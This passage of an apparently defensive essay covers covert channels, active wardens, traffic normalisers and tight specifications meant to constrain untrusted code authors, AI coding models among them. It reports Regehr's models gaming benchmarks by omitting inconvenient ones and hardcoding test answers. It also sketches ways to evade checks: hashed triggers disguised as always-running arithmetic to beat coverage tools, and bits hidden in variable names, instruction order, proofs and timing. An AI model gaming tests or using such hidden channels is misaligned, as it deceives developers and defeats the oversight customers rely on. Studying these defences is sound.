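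### Hidden messages and their receivers

A hidden message is useful only if somebody outside can find and read it. One participant in the discussion therefore objected that the gate could look for messages the same way the receiver does and block them. This works unless the receiver has information the gate lacks, such as a secret key.

Murdoch and Lewis, in *Embedding Covert Channels into TCP/IP*, studied messages hidden in the headers of internet packets. They found that simple schemes are easy to detect, because header fields that seem random have a structure that the hidden data disturbs. But they designed a scheme that imitates this structure, so a watcher without the key cannot show that a message exists.

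A hidden channel is fragile when the parties using it share no key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found that the number of errors a warden must introduce to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent data that hides the message. If 100 errors are enough for a cover of 10,000 symbols (1%), about 1,000 should be enough for a million (0.1%). This result helps against two parties who still have to agree on a key through the channel, but a hostile author can avoid the problem by writing a key into the program and keeping a copy.

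It is less clear whether a language model could do this in its own text. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limits on what AI systems can hide in their outputs as an open problem. It notes that cryptographically strong methods usually need much deeper circuits than a language model evaluates, so a model may be unable to learn them. This limit offers little protection when the model writes code, because the program can do the encryption.

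### Regehr's zero degrees of freedom

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (2026), John Regehr proposes a similar policy to address careless work. He argues that a coding model cannot be trusted with any choice it could make badly, so developers should give it "executable oracles", programs that automatically check some aspect of the code, until it has as little freedom as possible. He calls zero freedom an aspiration.

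One of Regehr's examples is a C compiler written by Anthropic's model Claude. The compiler passed a large set of tests but still had 34 serious bugs that made it mistranslate programs. Regehr says the model would have prevented these bugs if it had used the compiler-testing tools Csmith and YARPGen while it worked. The compiler also produced slow code, since nothing had measured speed. He guesses that the model would have done better with a count of the instructions the compiled programs executed.

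Regehr's most successful example is a compiler component that works out, before a program runs, which bits of a number are certain. If x and y are both even, say, the last bit of x + y must be 0. The component is sound if it never claims a bit wrongly, and precise if it identifies as many bits as it can. It is easy to be sound by claiming nothing, or precise by claiming every bit. Regehr gave OpenAI's coding model Codex one tool to check soundness and another to measure precision, and Codex produced better results than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his own group's research. Requiring the component to be sound and as precise as possible would leave only one answer for each input. Nothing restricted how the code was written, though, and Codex wrote very long functions. Regehr would address this by capping their size.

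He found no good oracle for several other qualities:

- In JustHTML, a parser for web pages, the model produced a poor overall structure, and the developer had to guide it through reorganising the code.
- A model that Regehr asked for a small addition to a compiler also wrote an elaborate system for coordinating parallel tasks, although the compiler ran only one task at a time.
- Appearance needs a person to look at it.
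- Automated tests can miss security faults, such as the misuse of a cryptographic library.

He concludes that code from current models is generally unsuitable where such qualities matter.

Regehr's models cheated to score well, by leaving out inconvenient benchmarks and writing the answers to particular tests into the program. An author with a hidden purpose could instead score perfectly and act only when a hashed trigger arrived. One of Regehr's oracles, a coverage tool, might still help because it lists code that never runs during testing, which would include the branch behind the trigger. The author could get around this by replacing the branch with arithmetic that always runs and changes the result only when the hash matches.

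Dougherty and a co-author consider a compromise in which the customer fully specifies the part of a program that handles, say, credit card data and leaves the design of the screens to the model. They add that any part of a program, including the screens, can turn out to matter for security.

### When the specification becomes a program

The condition r² ≤ n < (r+1)² allows only one integer square root r for each n, but doesn't say how to find it. Anyone can turn the condition into a program that tries r = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it holds. This partly supports the familiar objection that a specification detailed enough to leave nothing open is itself code, so writing it saves no work. But the program takes four tries for n = 10 and could take 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit n, so a practical program needs a faster method that the specification doesn't provide.

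A customer who writes a complete specification of this kind therefore already has a correct program, which tries every answer, and needs the author only if that program is too slow. In that case, the specification is still worth writing because it is much shorter and easier to check than a fast program.

For a user interface or a set of business rules, the shortest complete description may be about as long as the code. The customer then has as much to read as before, and mistakes or hidden functions can be written into the specification instead.

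### A trial on internet traffic

Network engineers have tried normal forms on a large scale. Each internet packet starts with headers, whose fields determine how routers and the receiving computer handle it. Many field values have no effect in a particular packet. The urgent pointer, a 16-bit field, has a meaning only when a flag called URG is 1. When URG is 0, a sender can hide 16 bits there, much as Fern's Trojan used the idle cycles of a bus. A traffic normaliser, a machine between a site and the internet, can erase the hidden bits by overwriting the field with zeros.

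In *Network Intrusion Detection*, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich designed a normaliser to stop attackers from evading intrusion detectors. A detector watches traffic but can't always determine how the receiving computer will interpret it. If an attacker sends two different versions of the same stretch of text, some computers keep the first to arrive and others keep the second, so the detector may read "nice" where the victim reads "root". The normaliser removes this ambiguity by letting only one version through.

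They went through the headers field by field and found more than 70 possible normalisations. They recommend normalising even where they know of no attack, since this may remove "the degrees of freedom to express the attack". Several of the changes to the main header have a price:

| Field | Change | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved bit | set to 0 | nothing |
| Padding | set to 0 | nothing |
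| Quality-of-service bits | set to 0 | priority for some traffic, at sites that use it |
| "Don't fragment" flag | set to 0 | a method for finding the largest packet that a route can carry |
| Number of hops remaining | raised to a minimum | the diagnostic tool traceroute; packets may also circulate forever |
| Options | removed | some diagnostic tools |

A value that doesn't matter today may also matter later. Engineers had recently started using some of the quality-of-service bits to warn of congestion, and some firewalls not designed for this discarded packets with those bits set.

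Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, used the same technique against hidden messages. An active warden alters messages, whereas the warden in Simmons' story mostly reads them. The paper's authors wrote software that hides data in network protocols, and a warden that stops it. The warden changes the traffic as much as possible while keeping the result acceptable to users. Human eyesight sets this limit for an image, but the protocol's specification sets it for a header, so the warden can identify exactly which values are free.

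They claim high assurance that a warden can completely eliminate "certain" covert channels in such structured data. The wording on an earlier project page from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) was "any". The narrower claim is easier to defend, because rewriting headers doesn't change the timing or length of packets. A warden could pad all packets to 1,500 bytes, but that would make a 60-byte packet 25 times as large.

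Murdoch and Lewis accept that an active warden can remove most or all of the data hidden in these headers. They add that it could not easily clean images without damaging them, and that it may slow the network and need a lot of memory. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes senders that automatically adjust their method to get past a filter. Adjusting would not help if the warden overwrote every free value, but if it leaves some fields unchanged to keep traceroute working, such a sender could find and use them.

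Handley and colleagues also concede that a normaliser can do little if the computers at both ends are compromised. This is the case when a hostile author wrote the program inside the network and controls a receiver outside it. The author can then put the message in the packets' contents instead of their headers. To stop this, a site has to normalise the program's output too, which is practical for a list of accounts, where an exact rule defines which differences matter, but much harder for an essay or a photograph.

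### What a unique answer still leaves open

A specification that allows only one answer per input still lets the author choose the text of the program. An author who picks one of two names for each of 20 variables can send 20 bits to anyone who reads the code. Renaming all variables by a fixed rule removes this channel, but the author can still vary the order of independent instructions. Hiding the code from everyone except the machine that runs it would be more thorough, but it would also prevent people from reviewing it. The proof that the program meets its specification can also carry a message, so the customer can have the checker report only whether the proof is valid, then delete the proof.

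Timing also stays open, as Jaeger and Hardin show with a delay before a correctly sorted list. The gate could hold every answer until a fixed time after the request, but every call would then take as long as the slowest one. If it released answers only at the end of each second, and the program could take up to eight seconds, the delay would still carry three bits per call.

Finally, the only permitted answer may be harmful. Suppose a specification requires the login manager to list accounts in ascending order of their passwords, and no two passwords are the same. Each call has exactly one correct answer, so even an honest programmer would have to implement the leak. Bob could repeatedly change his own password and check whether his name comes before or after the administrator's. He would find a 40-bit password in about 40 steps, as in the original leak. The uniqueness proof succeeds for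 this specification, but a noninterference check rejects it.
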